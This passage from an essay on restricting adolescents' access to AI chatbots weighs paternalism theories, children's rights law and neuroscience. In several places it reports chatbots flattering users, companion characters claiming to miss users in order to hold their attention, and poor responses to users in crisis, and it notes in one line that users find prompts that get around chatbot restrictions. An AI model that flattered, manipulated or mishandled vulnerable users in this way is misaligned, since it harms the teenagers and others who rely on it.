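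A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts or plan to drop out of school threatens the open future that Feinberg wanted to protect. Most conversations do not, since an hour of role-play leaves a teenager as free as before to choose a career or faith. Keeping information from her can also narrow her future. Feinberg's argument therefore supports strong measures against a few severe harms, but gives little support to keeping adolescents away from chatbots in general. The case for doing so would be stronger if heavy use weakens abilities they will need later, as the Turkish mathematics trial suggests it might.

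Feinberg's argument also depends on the child's lacking the capacity to choose. He accepted that nobody may override a mature adult's choice to protect that adult's future options, but he thought a 15-year-old was different because a 15-year-old cannot fully appreciate what an irrevocable decision will mean over a lifetime. LaFollette replies that hardly anyone can, citing a 40-year-old chain smoker and a 29-year-old who cycles without a helmet. A standard strict enough to exclude most 15-year-olds would also exclude many adults, and relaxing it enough to include most adults would let in most older teenagers.

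Adolescence is more than preparation for adulthood. In *The New Law of the Child*, Dailey and Rosenbury object that the law reduces children's interests to being dependent and becoming autonomous. They want the law to serve children's present interests too, including encountering new ideas, expressing an identity and having relationships with people other than their parents.

### Choices that are not yet one's own

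Schapiro's *What is a child?* (1999) tries to explain when it could be right to treat someone like a child, which she takes to mean treating her "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy for young people, summarises her answer in an essay also called *What is a child*. Schapiro compares a child to a territory without a government, because the child has many desires but no settled authority among them to decide which ones to act on. On this account, an adult has "pulled herself together" around a plan of life and can speak in her own voice. Children work towards this partly by playing at being different people. Adolescents do it more earnestly, through intense but provisional attachments to friends and celebrities.

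In a later essay, *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro distinguishes making bad choices from not yet making choices of one's own. She imagines a friend who, during a severe depression, decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. The decision's foolishness alone would not entitle anyone to trick her out of it, because adults may make foolish decisions. Tricking her might be justified, though, because the depression has taken over her thinking and the decision is not really her own. Schapiro considers childhood a comparable condition, except that the child is not yet herself, while the friend is no longer herself. She argues that adults may govern children only if they protect children's interests, help them learn to govern themselves, and give them reasons of principle instead of bare commands.

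Between the two essays, Schapiro changed her mind about whether children gain authority over their lives one area at a time, which matters for their access to chatbots. In 1999 she thought they did. On that view, a 15-year-old might already have the right to decide whom she talks to about her feelings, though not the right to take on debts. By 2003 Schapiro held that adults have authority over children in every area, and that a child's skill at a particular activity matters only when adults decide how much freedom to allow. On the later view, the 15-year-old has no right to decide whom she talks to, but adults who refuse her without a good reason misuse their authority.

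The main difficulty is that turning 18 does not reliably mark when people acquire a settled self. The PLATO essay points out that some adults have no plan of life, some people under 17 do, and the search for oneself can last a lifetime. Franklin-Hall cites identity research in which many adults lacked firm commitments or had never questioned the values they grew up with. Schapiro deliberately left distinctions within childhood, such as between young children and adolescents, for later work. Her account explains a parent's authority over a toddler much better than a government's authority over a 17-year-old.

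### The beginning of a life

Franklin-Hall accepts that many adolescents meet the minimum standard of competence that society demands of adults, but argues that adults may restrict them anyway. In his account, liberals who want equal rights for nearly all adults have to set that standard low, but as parents and teachers they aim much higher, at self-discipline, independent thought and a wide range of skills. Adolescents meet the low standard years before they reach the higher aims. If competence alone gave people the full right to decide for themselves, parents and schools would have to give up their authority while much of a teenager's education was still to come.

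He solves this by separating control over particular choices from control over the shape of one's life, which he calls life authorship. A man with a family and a career can be the author of his life even though advertisers manipulate him daily and a caffeine addiction takes up much of his day. Restricting adults the way parents restrict teenagers would interrupt lives already under way, whereas restricting teenagers for a few years only delays the start of an independent life, provided everyone knows the restrictions will end. A mother can therefore reasonably supervise her 16-year-old more closely than her 22-year-old, even if she thinks the 16-year-old is more mature.

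This is hard paternalism, because it permits adults to override choices that are fully a teenager's own, but Franklin-Hall limits it. The restriction must be sincerely meant for the adolescent's good and likely to achieve it. It must not force anyone to violate deep moral or religious convictions. It must also leave an adequate range of options for adult life. Parents may therefore stop a teenager from imprudently quitting school to become a musician, but nobody may force a teenager to carry a pregnancy to term. A competent adolescent who is unlikely to live long should have adult freedom sooner. The age of majority is largely a convention, which a society may move up or down within reason.

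One objection is that a temporary loss of autonomy is still a loss. Franklin-Hall admits that teenagers lose control over particular choices, but he thinks they do not generally find sincere and judicious restrictions demeaning. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, is less sure, observing that being treated like a child often offends even a child's dignity and that a four-year-old can resent it. Franklin-Hall's argument also works best for choices that can be postponed, such as leaving school or signing a lease. It works less well for company and advice, because access to an AI companion at 18 does not help a 15-year-old who has nobody to confide in now.

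### Childhood as a set of rules

In 2009 Laura Dekker, a 13-year-old Dutch girl, planned to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone. She was an accomplished sailor, and a psychological report found that the voyage would not hinder her social and emotional development. A court in Utrecht still ruled, when she was 14, that she was too young, especially without better safety equipment, and put her under the guardianship of child protection authorities until the following July (ABA Journal, *Dutch Court Backs Mom, Says 14 Is Too Young*). That month a court cleared her to leave (PDB Magazine, *14-year-old to sail solo*, 2010), and she completed the voyage in January 2012.

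Anderson and Claassen (2012), in *Sailing Alone*, use the case of Laura Dekker, a Dutch 13-year-old who wanted to sail around the world alone, to set out a "demarcation dilemma". Fairness seems to demand that people with the same competence have the same freedom, whatever their age. Yet a rule that looks only at competence ignores childhood as a distinct stage of life with a definite end. They propose treating childhood as a regime, a set of rules that belong together. Children have limited liability for what they do, parents have a duty to supervise them, age thresholds mark the stages, and the whole arrangement is meant to let autonomy develop. Anderson and Claassen conclude that it is better, all things considered, not to let individual children qualify for adulthood by passing tests that ignore age.

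The regime view weakens an argument OpenAI made in its answer to the Raine family's suit, that a 16-year-old had broken its terms of use. If adolescents have less freedom partly because they bear less responsibility, a company can hardly hold them to its terms as though they were adults.

Still, a good reason not to declare Dekker an adult at 13 is not by itself a reason to stop her from sailing. The Dutch courts considered her case, including her boat and her preparations, and eventually let her go, while she remained legally a child in every other respect. A regime of childhood can include exceptions, and it can ban or permit almost anything, so appealing to the regime does not show which rule about chatbots belongs in it.

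A regime can also give adolescents authority gradually. *Transitional paternalism*, a paper on medical consent, argues for a period in which adults reduce their protection of competent adolescents without withdrawing it completely. The adolescent and others share the power to decide during this period. A 16-year-old's consent may be enough for doctors to treat her, while her refusal does not stop them if someone else with authority agrees. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would let her open an account on her own but not switch off a safeguard without someone else's agreement.

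Philosophers who emphasise children's capacities share some ground with those who emphasise protection. *The Philosophy of Childhood*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places Franklin-Hall with Anderson and Claassen among those who would protect even capable children when a decision might have very bad consequences. It contrasts them with Mullin, who defines autonomy modestly, as governing oneself in the service of what one cares about, and thinks that even fairly young children do this in parts of their lives. But Mullin also accepts paternalism when a child is ill-informed, extremely impulsive or at risk of significant harm, so both sides need to know how much harm is likely.

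### Three cases

Suppose Bridget, the hypothetical 15-year-old, asks her general-purpose assistant whether being attracted to a girl in her class means she is gay. None of these theories gives much reason to stop her. Her question closes off no future option. She is trying to work out who she is, which Schapiro thinks adults should help her do. Franklin-Hall permits only restrictions that are likely to benefit her, and it is hard to see how silence would. Anderson and Claassen give parents a duty to supervise. That duty might give her parents a reason to know she uses the assistant, but not to forbid the question. English law already lets some under-16s get confidential medical advice, under the Gillick ruling.

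The danger is that the chatbot will answer badly. Unlike a ban on all chatbots, requiring its maker to improve the answers takes no choice away from Bridget, so it is not paternalism towards her. Drerup (2017), in *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?*, notes a widespread consensus that educational paternalism is legitimate only within principled limits of time and domain. A ban on every chatbot until 18 is limited in time but not in domain, because it covers everything a chatbot can do, including answering Bridget's question.

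Owen, also hypothetical, is 17 and has carried on a romance with a character on a companion app for four months. The role-play is not sexually explicit, so the usual age limit for sexual material does not apply. He sleeps and studies normally, and he values the conversations because they have made it easier for him to talk about his feelings.

A soft paternalist would check whether Owen's choice is really his own. Owen may not know that the character feels nothing, or that the company can alter or delete it at any time, but someone can tell him. He may also be unable to stop using the app, and a week without it would help to show whether he can. If he knows these things and can stop, soft paternalism gives no further reason to interfere.

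That leaves hard paternalism, which Franklin-Hall would allow in principle because Owen is at the beginning of his life and would still have every ordinary opportunity for love and friendship. But the restriction has to be likely to help him, and nobody has followed adolescents like Owen for long enough to know whether it would. The companion chatbots' poor performance in the crisis audit is a stronger reason to worry. It is a good argument for making the app handle emergencies properly before it serves anyone his age, but a weaker one for ending a romance with an app that already does.

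Defenders of a ban can reply that Owen loses little by waiting a year, but his loss depends partly on how much he values the relationship. A rule for 17-year-olds should give some weight to a stable, well-informed attachment. Schapiro's account of play offers arguments for both sides. Trying out a role is part of how people acquire a self, but an AI partner that never tires of Owen or leaves may teach him little about living with someone who might.

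Under the GUARD Act, the company would have to turn Owen away a month before his 18th birthday but could serve him a month after it, although his judgement would be the same. Anyone who bases the restriction on capacity can defend this difference only as administratively convenient, which raises the question of whether a fixed line is fair. Franklin-Hall has a better explanation. Owen has always known that he would gain full authority on a set date, and waiting for it is a normal part of a life he will soon direct himself. On this view, a wait of a few weeks does him little wrong.

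This explains why Owen gains the right to choose at 18, but not why the app would become any safer for him. If he cannot stop using it, or has misunderstood what it is, the soft paternalist has the same grounds for stepping in before and after he turns 18. Safeguards that rest on those grounds, such as a plain statement that the character is not human and a competent response to a user in danger, should therefore continue into adulthood. Under a complete ban, Owen would also first use companion apps at 18, with every adult feature available and his parents no longer in charge. *Transitional paternalism* warns against making the change in a single step like this.

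### Whether practice makes people autonomous

LaFollette thinks restrictions can produce the incapacity they are meant to guard against. He says several things make children's decisions worse, including ignorance, a weak grasp of consequences, emotional instability and lack of practice, which aggravates the others. Someone who has never had to live with the results of a decision has little reason to find out the relevant facts and little sense of why they matter. He quotes Mill, who compared mental and moral powers to muscles that improve only with use.

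LaFollette proposes widening a child's freedom in three stages. Parents first give the child small, carefully limited choices and stand ready to step in. Later they let the child make mistakes that hurt a little, and intervene only when a decision looks dangerous or highly damaging. With an older adolescent they intervene rarely, and usually by talking. *The Philosophy of Childhood* describes how adults can support autonomy by giving relevant information, explaining their requests and offering structured choices that reflect the child's own views. *Developing autonomy and transitional paternalism* applies the same reasoning to medicine and recommends involving young people in important decisions because taking part is central to learning self-government.

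The claim is plausible, but it does not imply that more freedom always teaches more. Franklin-Hall doubts that giving adolescents as much control as possible over their schools is the best way to produce autonomous adults. Practice works when its consequences are clear enough to learn from and mild enough to survive. Giving 12-year-olds cigarettes, for example, would be a bad way to teach them to refuse cigarettes. A chatbot that flatters its users gives them poor feedback on bad plans. Using a chatbot can also replace the effort of deciding, much as the ordinary chatbot seems to have replaced the Turkish students' effort at mathematics.

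Adolescents do seem to need practice in dealing with chatbots themselves, whose answers children may trust too readily. They could learn some caution in a classroom, but they learn mostly from experience when to doubt a confident answer, or when to close the app and call a friend. A 15-year-old can get that experience with a parent nearby. This is a good argument for some supervised use of a general-purpose assistant before 18. It is a much weaker argument for using a companion app, since few people need to be good at using one as adults.

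### Products built to hold attention

Supporters of a ban can answer all these worries about freedom by arguing that objections to paternalism assume a free choice. If a company has designed its app to keep a teenager talking, the teenager is already acting under the company's influence, and a government that intervenes may not be overriding a choice that was really the teenager's own.

The strength of the case for paternalism depends on what the product does. Feinberg would set aside a choice driven by a powerful addiction, but not one that came from ordinary weakness of will. The case has force for young people who repeatedly try and fail to cut down. Common Sense Media's survey suggests that most adolescents are not in that position. Franklin-Hall's example of a man with a caffeine habit illustrates how people can be manipulated a good deal and still run their own lives.

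Schapiro counts deception, like force and coercion, as a way of denying someone a choice, because a deceived person does not know what she is agreeing to. A chatbot character that says it misses its user deceives him if he believes it. If he doesn't, the line works more like a cliffhanger at the end of an episode, which makes him want to come back but leaves the decision to him.

Even when a product interferes with choice, the natural remedy is to stop the interference. When a salesman cheats a customer, the law acts against the salesman and leaves the customer free to shop. New York's rule against chatbots professing human emotions to minors takes this approach, and it restores some of the user's freedom instead of replacing the company's control with the state's. Excluding the user makes sense only if the product could not work without the manipulation or if regulators cannot make the company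 remove it. One of these conditions may hold for an app whose whole appeal is simulated love, but neither holds for an assistant that helps with algebra.

Manipulative design also works on adults. Flattery swayed adult participants in the experiment that Nagata and colleagues describe. Anyone who uses this argument to restrict only teenagers has to show that teenagers resist such design less well than adults do.

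## Evolving capacities in children's rights law

A legislature that sets an age limit has to decide exactly when a teenager's choices should bind other people, a question philosophers can leave open. International law offers a standard. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives rights to everyone under 18 and ties the exercise of those rights to children's "evolving capacities", so that adults direct children less as they become able to act alone. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention, so it binds Britain, Australia and every EU country, but not the American legislators behind the GUARD Act or the New York and California laws. In many of the countries it binds, including England, a court cannot overturn a statute merely for breaching it.

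### Article 5 and the rights around it

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect the right and duty of parents, and of others responsible for a child, to give "appropriate direction and guidance" as the child exercises her rights. The guidance must be consistent with her evolving capacities. She holds the rights from birth, but adults may steer her use of them less as she grows. A father may pick every book his six-year-old reads, but he would be overreaching if he still did so when she was 16. Article 5 mentions no age and gives governments no separate power to direct children.

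Several other articles bear on whether a child may use a chatbot.

| Article | What it covers | Where chatbots come in |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any media the child chooses | Questions to an assistant, and its answers |
| 16 | Protection from arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy | What a company stores, what a parent reads, how a service checks ages |
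| 17 | Access to information from diverse sources, and guidelines against injurious material | Health information, and limits on what a chatbot may tell a child |
| 19 | Protection from violence, abuse and neglect by parents or other carers | The child who turns to a chatbot because home is dangerous |
| 31 | Rest, leisure and play suited to the child's age | Stories, games and role-play |
| 36 | Protection from forms of exploitation that the other articles do not cover | Products that profit from a child's loneliness |

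Article 36 fits the complaint of those who support restrictions better than Article 19 does, because the wording of Article 19 covers harm to a child in the care of a parent, guardian or other person, and a companion app is not a person.

Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" whenever legislatures, courts or public authorities act on matters concerning children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says that anyone assessing a child's best interests must have regard to all her rights, including the right to information. On this reading, a government that relied on Article 3 to justify a whole ban would have to consider those rights too. *Getting Children’s Safety Online Right* (May 2026), a brief on regulation from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), likewise calls best interests a legal standard that "cannot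 be selectively invoked by governments or companies".

Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views has the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give them weight according to her age and maturity. The article does not give children the right to decide, so a parliament need not give teenagers a veto over a chatbot law, but it must listen to them before passing one. Peggy Hicks, who presented the brief for OHCHR, told reporters that several governments considering age limits had neglected this.

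### Three readings of the principle

The standard account of evolving capacities comes from Lansdown (2005), who studied the idea for UNICEF and Save the Children and identified three readings of it. On the developmental reading, states must provide the conditions in which children's capacities grow, such as schooling and health care. On the participatory reading, adults must respect the capacities children already have and hand decisions over to them as their competence increases. On the protective reading, children have a right to be kept from harms they cannot yet manage, and this protection shrinks as they mature.

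The three readings can lead to different chatbot policies. A minister who wants to bar 15-year-olds from companion apps can appeal to the protective reading, and a 15-year-old who objects can appeal to the participatory one. The developmental reading would favour a tutoring chatbot that gives hints over one that does the homework. Save the Children's summary of *The Evolving Capacities of the Child* (2005) links protection and participation by stating that, as children gain competence, they need less protection and can take more responsibility. This principle works well for crossing a road but less well for a product built to flatter its users, because such a product sways competent adults too.

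Varadan (2019), in *The Principle of Evolving Capacities under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child*, argues that Lansdown's scheme does not explain how the principle works as law. The phrase "evolving capacities" began in Article 5 as a condition on parents' guidance. The Committee has since used it more than 80 times, in 19 of its first 23 general comments, the documents in which it interprets the treaty. Varadan finds that the Committee uses it to affirm that children can exercise rights themselves, to interpret other articles, and to guide states when they make policy.

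The critique matters for age limits because a law that bars 15-year-olds from a service is not parental guidance. Anyone who cites evolving capacities for or against such a law is relying on the Committee's wider use of the phrase. A sceptical government could reply that it never agreed to this wider use, since general comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does. But the limits that Articles 13 and 16 place on restricting information and privacy still apply, whatever Article 5 means.

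UNICEF's research office returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Growing with Rights*. It keeps Lansdown's three-part scheme but calls the participatory part "emancipatory", meaning children's growing agency, not legal independence. Its discussion of protection is the most useful part for chatbots. UNICEF warns that overprotection can silence and disempower children, while underprotection can expose them to harm. Heavy restrictions on internet access, for example, can damage participation and privacy, while light ones can invite risk. On this view, a ban imposed out of excessive caution itself harms children.

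UNICEF holds that age alone is "never an adequate proxy for actual capacities", since a child's reasoning, self-control, social skills and moral understanding develop at different rates. It also accepts that the law needs fixed age limits in some contexts, to settle when a young person's choices take legal effect. These positions are compatible because an age limit can be a workable rule even though age is a poor measure of capacity. But a government that accepts both needs a reason for its limit other than the incapacity of everyone below it, perhaps the severity of the harm.

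### What the Committee says about age limits

The Committee has dealt with age limits most directly in its *General comment No. 20* (2016), on adolescence. Some limits set the age at which a young person can make a decision, for instance to consent to medical treatment or adoption. The Committee recommends that states set such ages, but that younger children who show sufficient understanding also be able to give or refuse consent. Other limits protect everyone below a certain age, however mature. The Committee wants a minimum age of 18 for marriage, recruitment into the armed forces, hazardous or exploitative work, and buying and consuming alcohol and tobacco, because of the degree of risk and harm. It wants no age limit on confidential medical advice.

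Much then depends on what one compares a chatbot to. When 15-year-old Bridget asks about contraception, she is doing something close to seeking medical advice, although nobody medically trained is answering. People who want to keep 17-year-old Owen from his companion app until he is 18 tend to compare it to tobacco. That comparison is weak on the evidence so far. Decades of research established that smoking kills a large share of long-term smokers, but the long-term effects of companion apps are unknown. Chatbots, unlike cigarettes, can also help with schoolwork.

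Five years later, the Committee addressed digital services in *General comment No. 25* (2021), for which it consulted 709 children in 28 countries. The document explicitly covers artificial intelligence, though it appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and it sets no minimum age for any online service. The Committee observes that children's competence develops "unevenly across areas of skill and activity", and tells states to ensure that companies offer services suited to children's evolving capacities, which a company that excludes everyone under 18 does not do.

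The comment also limits how states may restrict access. Any restriction on children's freedom of expression online, including a safety filter, should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and governments should explain the reasons to children in terms they can understand. Age ratings for digital games and recreation should not cut children off from the digital environment as a whole. The Committee calls for robust age verification for products the law already forbids to children, such as weapons, drugs and gambling, but this gives no guidance on which other products the law should forbid.

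The same document also gives supporters of restrictions much to cite. The Committee accepts precautionary measures and does not want digital devices to replace children's interactions with one another or with their parents. It also tells states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Taken literally, this would rule out both a companion character that tells a child it missed him and a tutoring program that cheers up a discouraged pupil. Because that reading is so broad, and the passage concerns freedom of thought, the Committee more likely had manipulation in mind. On health, the Committee wants children to have confidential access to trustworthy information and counselling from professionals or other trained people working under regulated oversight. Most chatbots that answer teenagers' questions about their bodies do not meet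 that standard.

### Judging capacity one decision at a time

English judges faced the same problem before the Convention existed. In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice and treatment without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked her local health authority to promise not to give any of them such advice or treatment without her consent. The authority refused, and she sued. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost in the House of Lords in October 1985 by three votes to two.

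Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide on a child's medical treatment ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. He set a high bar for contraception, requiring a girl to understand the moral and family questions and the emotional impact of pregnancy, as well as how the treatment worked. Lord Fraser's more practical test let a doctor provide contraception without parental consent if the girl understood the advice and would not agree to involve her parents, if she was likely to have sex with or without contraception, if her health would probably suffer without it, and if her best interests required it.

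Lawyers call a child who passes Lord Scarman's test Gillick competent. Competence is judged separately for each decision, so a 14-year-old may be able to consent to stitches but not to heart surgery. This differs from an age limit, which applies to everyone at the same age, and it matches the Committee's later remark about uneven development. By the same reasoning, a 15-year-old might be competent to ask an assistant about contraception but not to weigh up how months of intimacy with a simulated boyfriend could affect her.

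Somebody has to carry out the assessment, which limits the method in practice. A doctor can talk to one girl for twenty minutes, but a chatbot company cannot do that with millions of young users. An automated test of maturity would have to collect intimate information about children, whose privacy Article 16 protects, and they would soon share the right answers with each other. Gillick is also a ruling on parents' rights and doctors' duties under the common law. The judges did not rule out fixed ages set by Parliament, which has set many.

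A government can still use the reasoning without copying the procedure. It can set a separate rule for each decision a young person makes with a chatbot. It can also consider what a young person will do if turned away, as Lord Fraser did when he let the doctor help the girl partly because a refusal would leave her having sex without protection. A regulator could likewise ask whether a 15-year-old excluded from a well-run service will stop using chatbots or switch to a worse one.

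### A ban on all chatbots until 18

Article 13 allows a state to restrict the child's freedom to seek and receive information only by law, and only when the restriction is necessary for one of the purposes it lists. Human rights lawyers assess this with a sequence of questions called the proportionality test. Open Net Korea (2025), a digital rights group, has drafted principles that apply the test to "age gates", which admit only users above a certain age.

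A parliament that bars everyone under 18 from every chatbot must do so by a law clear enough for people to know what it covers. This is manageable, since New York's legislators found a workable broad definition, though people would argue over whether the law covers search engines that answer in dialogue. A company's own decision to exclude minors, like Character.AI's, is not a restriction by law. Companies have a responsibility to respect children's rights, as OHCHR notes, but the treaty's duties fall on states.

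The law also needs a legitimate aim. Article 13 lists the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The child's own good is not on the list, so a paternalist has to appeal to public health, which easily covers preventing suicide and mental illness. The standard of proof is more contentious. Open Net Korea wants substantial evidence of harm and rejects "intuition and anecdotes", while the Committee accepts precaution. The lawsuits and the crisis audit are more than anecdotes, and under either standard a government could probably show that the danger is real, though not how common it is.

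Next, the ban has to be capable of serving its aim. A measure that only partly works can pass this test, so the ban does not fail just because some teenagers will get round it. But it is too broad, because most of what adolescents do with chatbots is unconnected with that aim. Stopping a girl from checking an equation, for example, does nothing to prevent suicide.

A government must also show that no milder measure would do. It could require chatbots to respond competently in an emergency, or restrict only companion products. The crisis audit suggests that such measures would achieve a lot, since general assistants did far better than companions. A ban would still remove the risk more completely, as even the assistants sometimes responded poorly. But if a government could aim for zero risk, it could call any ban necessary, even one on bicycles. The question is therefore whether the extra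 safety justifies what adolescents would lose.

The ban would have serious drawbacks. Most of the older teenagers who used AI in Common Sense Media's survey had asked it about their health or body, and the ban would end that along with the homework help. Hicks asked what governments taking such broad steps would offer a child in an abusive home. Every adult would also have to prove their age to use a chatbot, and some teenagers would have no document to prove it with when they turned 18. The ban is clearly unjustified for 17-year-olds. The case is closer for ten-year-olds, who ask chatbots about private matters less often and have adults around them for much of the day. A government that wanted to exclude only ten-year-olds would have a respectable case, although the loss of homework help would still count against it.

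### A ban on sexual role-play only

Now suppose the law bans chatbots from sexual role-play with anyone under 18 and restricts nothing else. The definition should again be drawn carefully, so that it covers a chatbot that plays a sexual partner but not one that explains how contraception works or answers a girl who wonders whether she is gay.

The aim is easier to justify here than for the wider ban. It falls under both public morals and public health, and Article 34 obliges states to protect children from sexual exploitation and abuse. The rule also suits the aim, because it directly targets the conduct that causes concern and companies have considerable control over what their products write. That control is imperfect, since users find prompts that get around chatbots' restrictions and a determined teenager can run an unrestricted model on a home computer.

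A milder measure probably would not work as well. A warning would deter few 15-year-olds. Parental consent would be a poor safeguard, because a parent's agreement to a child's sexual role-play with a commercial product would itself be a cause for concern.

Adolescents lose little from a ban on sexual role-play, because they keep access to information, advice, stories and non-sexual company. Awkwardly, a British 16-year-old could lawfully have sex but not role-play it with a chatbot. The same inconsistency already exists for pornography, and the two acts differ because a company is selling one of them. The loss of privacy is modest if companies switch the function off by default and require proof of age only from adults who want it. Bridget would then not have to prove her age. The main danger is that a nervous company might refuse to discuss sex at all with users it suspects are young, which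 would deny them the information that Article 17 is meant to secure. A law that expressly protects health information, and penalises companies only for role-play, reduces that risk enough to justify the ban.

### When protection itself calls for an age limit

A defender of age limits can object that this argument favours access from the start, because it treats information as the right and protection as an exception that governments must justify. In the Convention, protection is a right too. Article 6 requires states to ensure children's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible", and Article 36 requires them to protect children from exploitation. A government that does nothing while 13-year-olds use a manipulative product may therefore be breaching the treaty. If so, the state is choosing between two rights of the same child, and it is less obvious that the burden of proof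 should fall on those who support the restriction.

The treaty's own use of ages supports the objection. Article 38 keeps children under 15 out of direct fighting in wars, Article 32 requires minimum ages for work, and Article 40 calls for a minimum age of criminal responsibility. Vosloo and Aptel's essay for UNICEF recommended clear age limits for AI systems, together with rules on consent, transparency and persuasive techniques. Another argument is that if governments must wait for long-term studies before acting, the children in those studies will bear whatever harm the studies find. An age limit is crude, but it intrudes less on a teenager than an assessment of her maturity would.

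The objection shows that the Convention allows states to set age limits before the science is complete, but it does not justify a ban on all chatbots. A child who evades the ban still has a right to protection, and only a safer product can protect her. Taking a general assistant away from a suicidal 17-year-old does not protect him if he then searches the web for the same information. The objection supports a ban on companion apps for younger adolescents much more strongly, because the simulated attachment that draws them in is also the suspected source of harm.

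### What rights bodies recommend now

Governments have moved quickly towards age limits, at least for social media. UNICEF (2026) counted almost 40 jurisdictions discussing, proposing or adopting them in April, up from a handful a year earlier. OHCHR's brief the following month was partly a response. In the accompanying statement (OHCHR, 2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that blanket social media bans were "not a one-off panacea" and that limiting access to unsafe platforms was not enough on its own.

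The brief is more open to restrictions on chatbots than that might suggest. It advises states to aim age limits at clearly identified harms, as they do with pornography and gambling, and adds that chatbot use may "similarly warrant age restrictions or design changes" to the features or services at issue. An agency report, published in The Star as *UN says protecting children online an 'urgent priority'* (2026), mentioned the age restrictions but not the design changes. Readers could have concluded that the UN had endorsed age limits for chatbots, when it had named them as one of two options.

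Hicks told reporters that nobody yet had a "gold standard". She liked Australia's willingness to publish the problems with its ban, including circumvention, and that its regulator was investigating platforms' design at the same time. She also warned that children who evade a ban may end up on services with fewer controls. Her evidence came from social media, where a ban can at least cover the ten largest firms. Companion apps are smaller and more numerous, so the problem could well be worse with them.

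UNICEF's June 2026 policy brief on chatbots, *When AI becomes a friend*, compares the rules in six jurisdictions and finds that few places have adopted measures specific to chatbots. UNICEF urges governments to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and divides responsibility among governments, companies, parents, schools and communities. The brief comes with separate recommendations for business.

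Children's rights campaigners want protection for all minors, which does not mean excluding them. In March 2026 the 5Rights Foundation (2026), a British charity, published a joint letter asking states to protect everyone under 18 in all the digital spaces children are likely to use, while recognising their evolving capacities. The letter cited five years of evidence that age-appropriate design improves children's experiences. The charity's July statement on AI added that most national AI strategies barely mention children, and called for safeguards in AI systems from the start.

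The Oversight Board, whose criticism of adults-only services came up earlier, is preparing a white paper on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds. It asked for evidence on how well minimum ages, parental controls, restrictions on dialogue and default settings work. In its reply, *Oversight Board Comment Submission* (2026), the Pakistan-based Digital Rights Foundation credits chatbots with helping children learn languages and find information, and lists risks to their health, privacy and development. The Board also asked how well chatbots recognise danger in languages with little training text. This matters for any age limit based on safety tests, because a chatbot that handles a crisis well in English may handle it badly in Pashto. Comments closed on 2 June, and the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) lists the white paper as upcoming.

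### Where states have a choice

The Convention does not allow a state to leave children with no safeguards against sexual role-play or dangerous advice, because the state has a duty to protect them. It also does not allow a state to shut 17-year-olds out of every chatbot, which restricts them too much. Most proposals under consideration fall between these two policies, and there the treaty leaves governments a good deal of discretion.

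Companion apps are the clearest example. One country could bar everyone under 18 from them, another could set the limit at 16 or require parental consent, and a third could admit teenagers but forbid the apps' characters from claiming to have feelings. Nothing in the Convention or the general comments identifies any one of these policies as correct. Each needs a definition narrow enough to exclude general assistants, a chance for affected teenagers to be heard, and reasons that a 15-year-old could understand. The consent model is further constrained because Article 5 requires parents' control to loosen as the child matures, and the Committee exempts preventive and counselling services from parental consent.

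An age limit of 18 needs more justification than one of 16, because it also restricts people whose capacities are closer to an adult's. The Committee expects governments to base age-appropriate measures on "the best and most up-to-date research available" from several disciplines. For Owen, the relevant research concerns how far judgement and self-control have developed by 17, and whether they weaken when emotions are involved.

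## Adolescent judgement and risk-taking: the evidence from neuroscience and psychology

Brain development alone doesn't justify keeping 17-year-old Owen off his companion app, though people who want to do so often cite it. A 20-year-old's brain is also still developing, and the GUARD Act would leave 20-year-olds free to use the same app. Defenders of an age limit have to say which abilities Owen still lacks, how far behind an adult he is, and whether the gap matters in the situations that chatbots create.

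### Two systems that mature at different speeds

The best-known explanation of teenage recklessness is the dual-systems account. In *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking*, Steinberg (2008) attributed the rise in risk-taking at the start of adolescence to changes around puberty in the brain's response to reward and social contact. The system that uses dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, undergoes major remodelling, and teenagers seek rewards more keenly, especially in front of friends. He attributed the later fall in risk-taking to self-control, which improves slowly through adolescence and into adulthood. In the years between, the desire for excitement is stronger than the ability to resist it. According to *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers*, a review of brain-imaging research, the reward system centres on the ventral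 striatum, deep in the brain, and the control system on the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front.

The neuroscientist B. J. Casey and colleagues proposed a similar "imbalance" model, in which children have immature reward and control systems, adults have mature ones, and only adolescents have a strong drive with weak control. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite, 2017) describes one of the findings Casey relies on. In a task where people press a button for most pictures and hold back for one kind, adolescents make more mistakes when they must hold back for a smiling face than for a neutral one.

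In Luna and Wright's version, self-control reaches adult levels by the middle teens, but the drive for reward then rises above the adult level for a few years. On Steinberg's account, Owen still lacks some of an adult's self-control. If Luna and Wright are right, he already has it but feels a stronger pull towards rewards, so a rule that weakened that pull would help him more than an age limit meant to give his self-control time to improve.

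### What brain scans measure

Magnetic resonance imaging gives researchers two kinds of evidence. Structural scans measure the size and composition of brain regions. Functional scans, taken while a person does a task, track blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells have been working harder. Neither records thoughts or decisions, and the published results are nearly always averages over a group.

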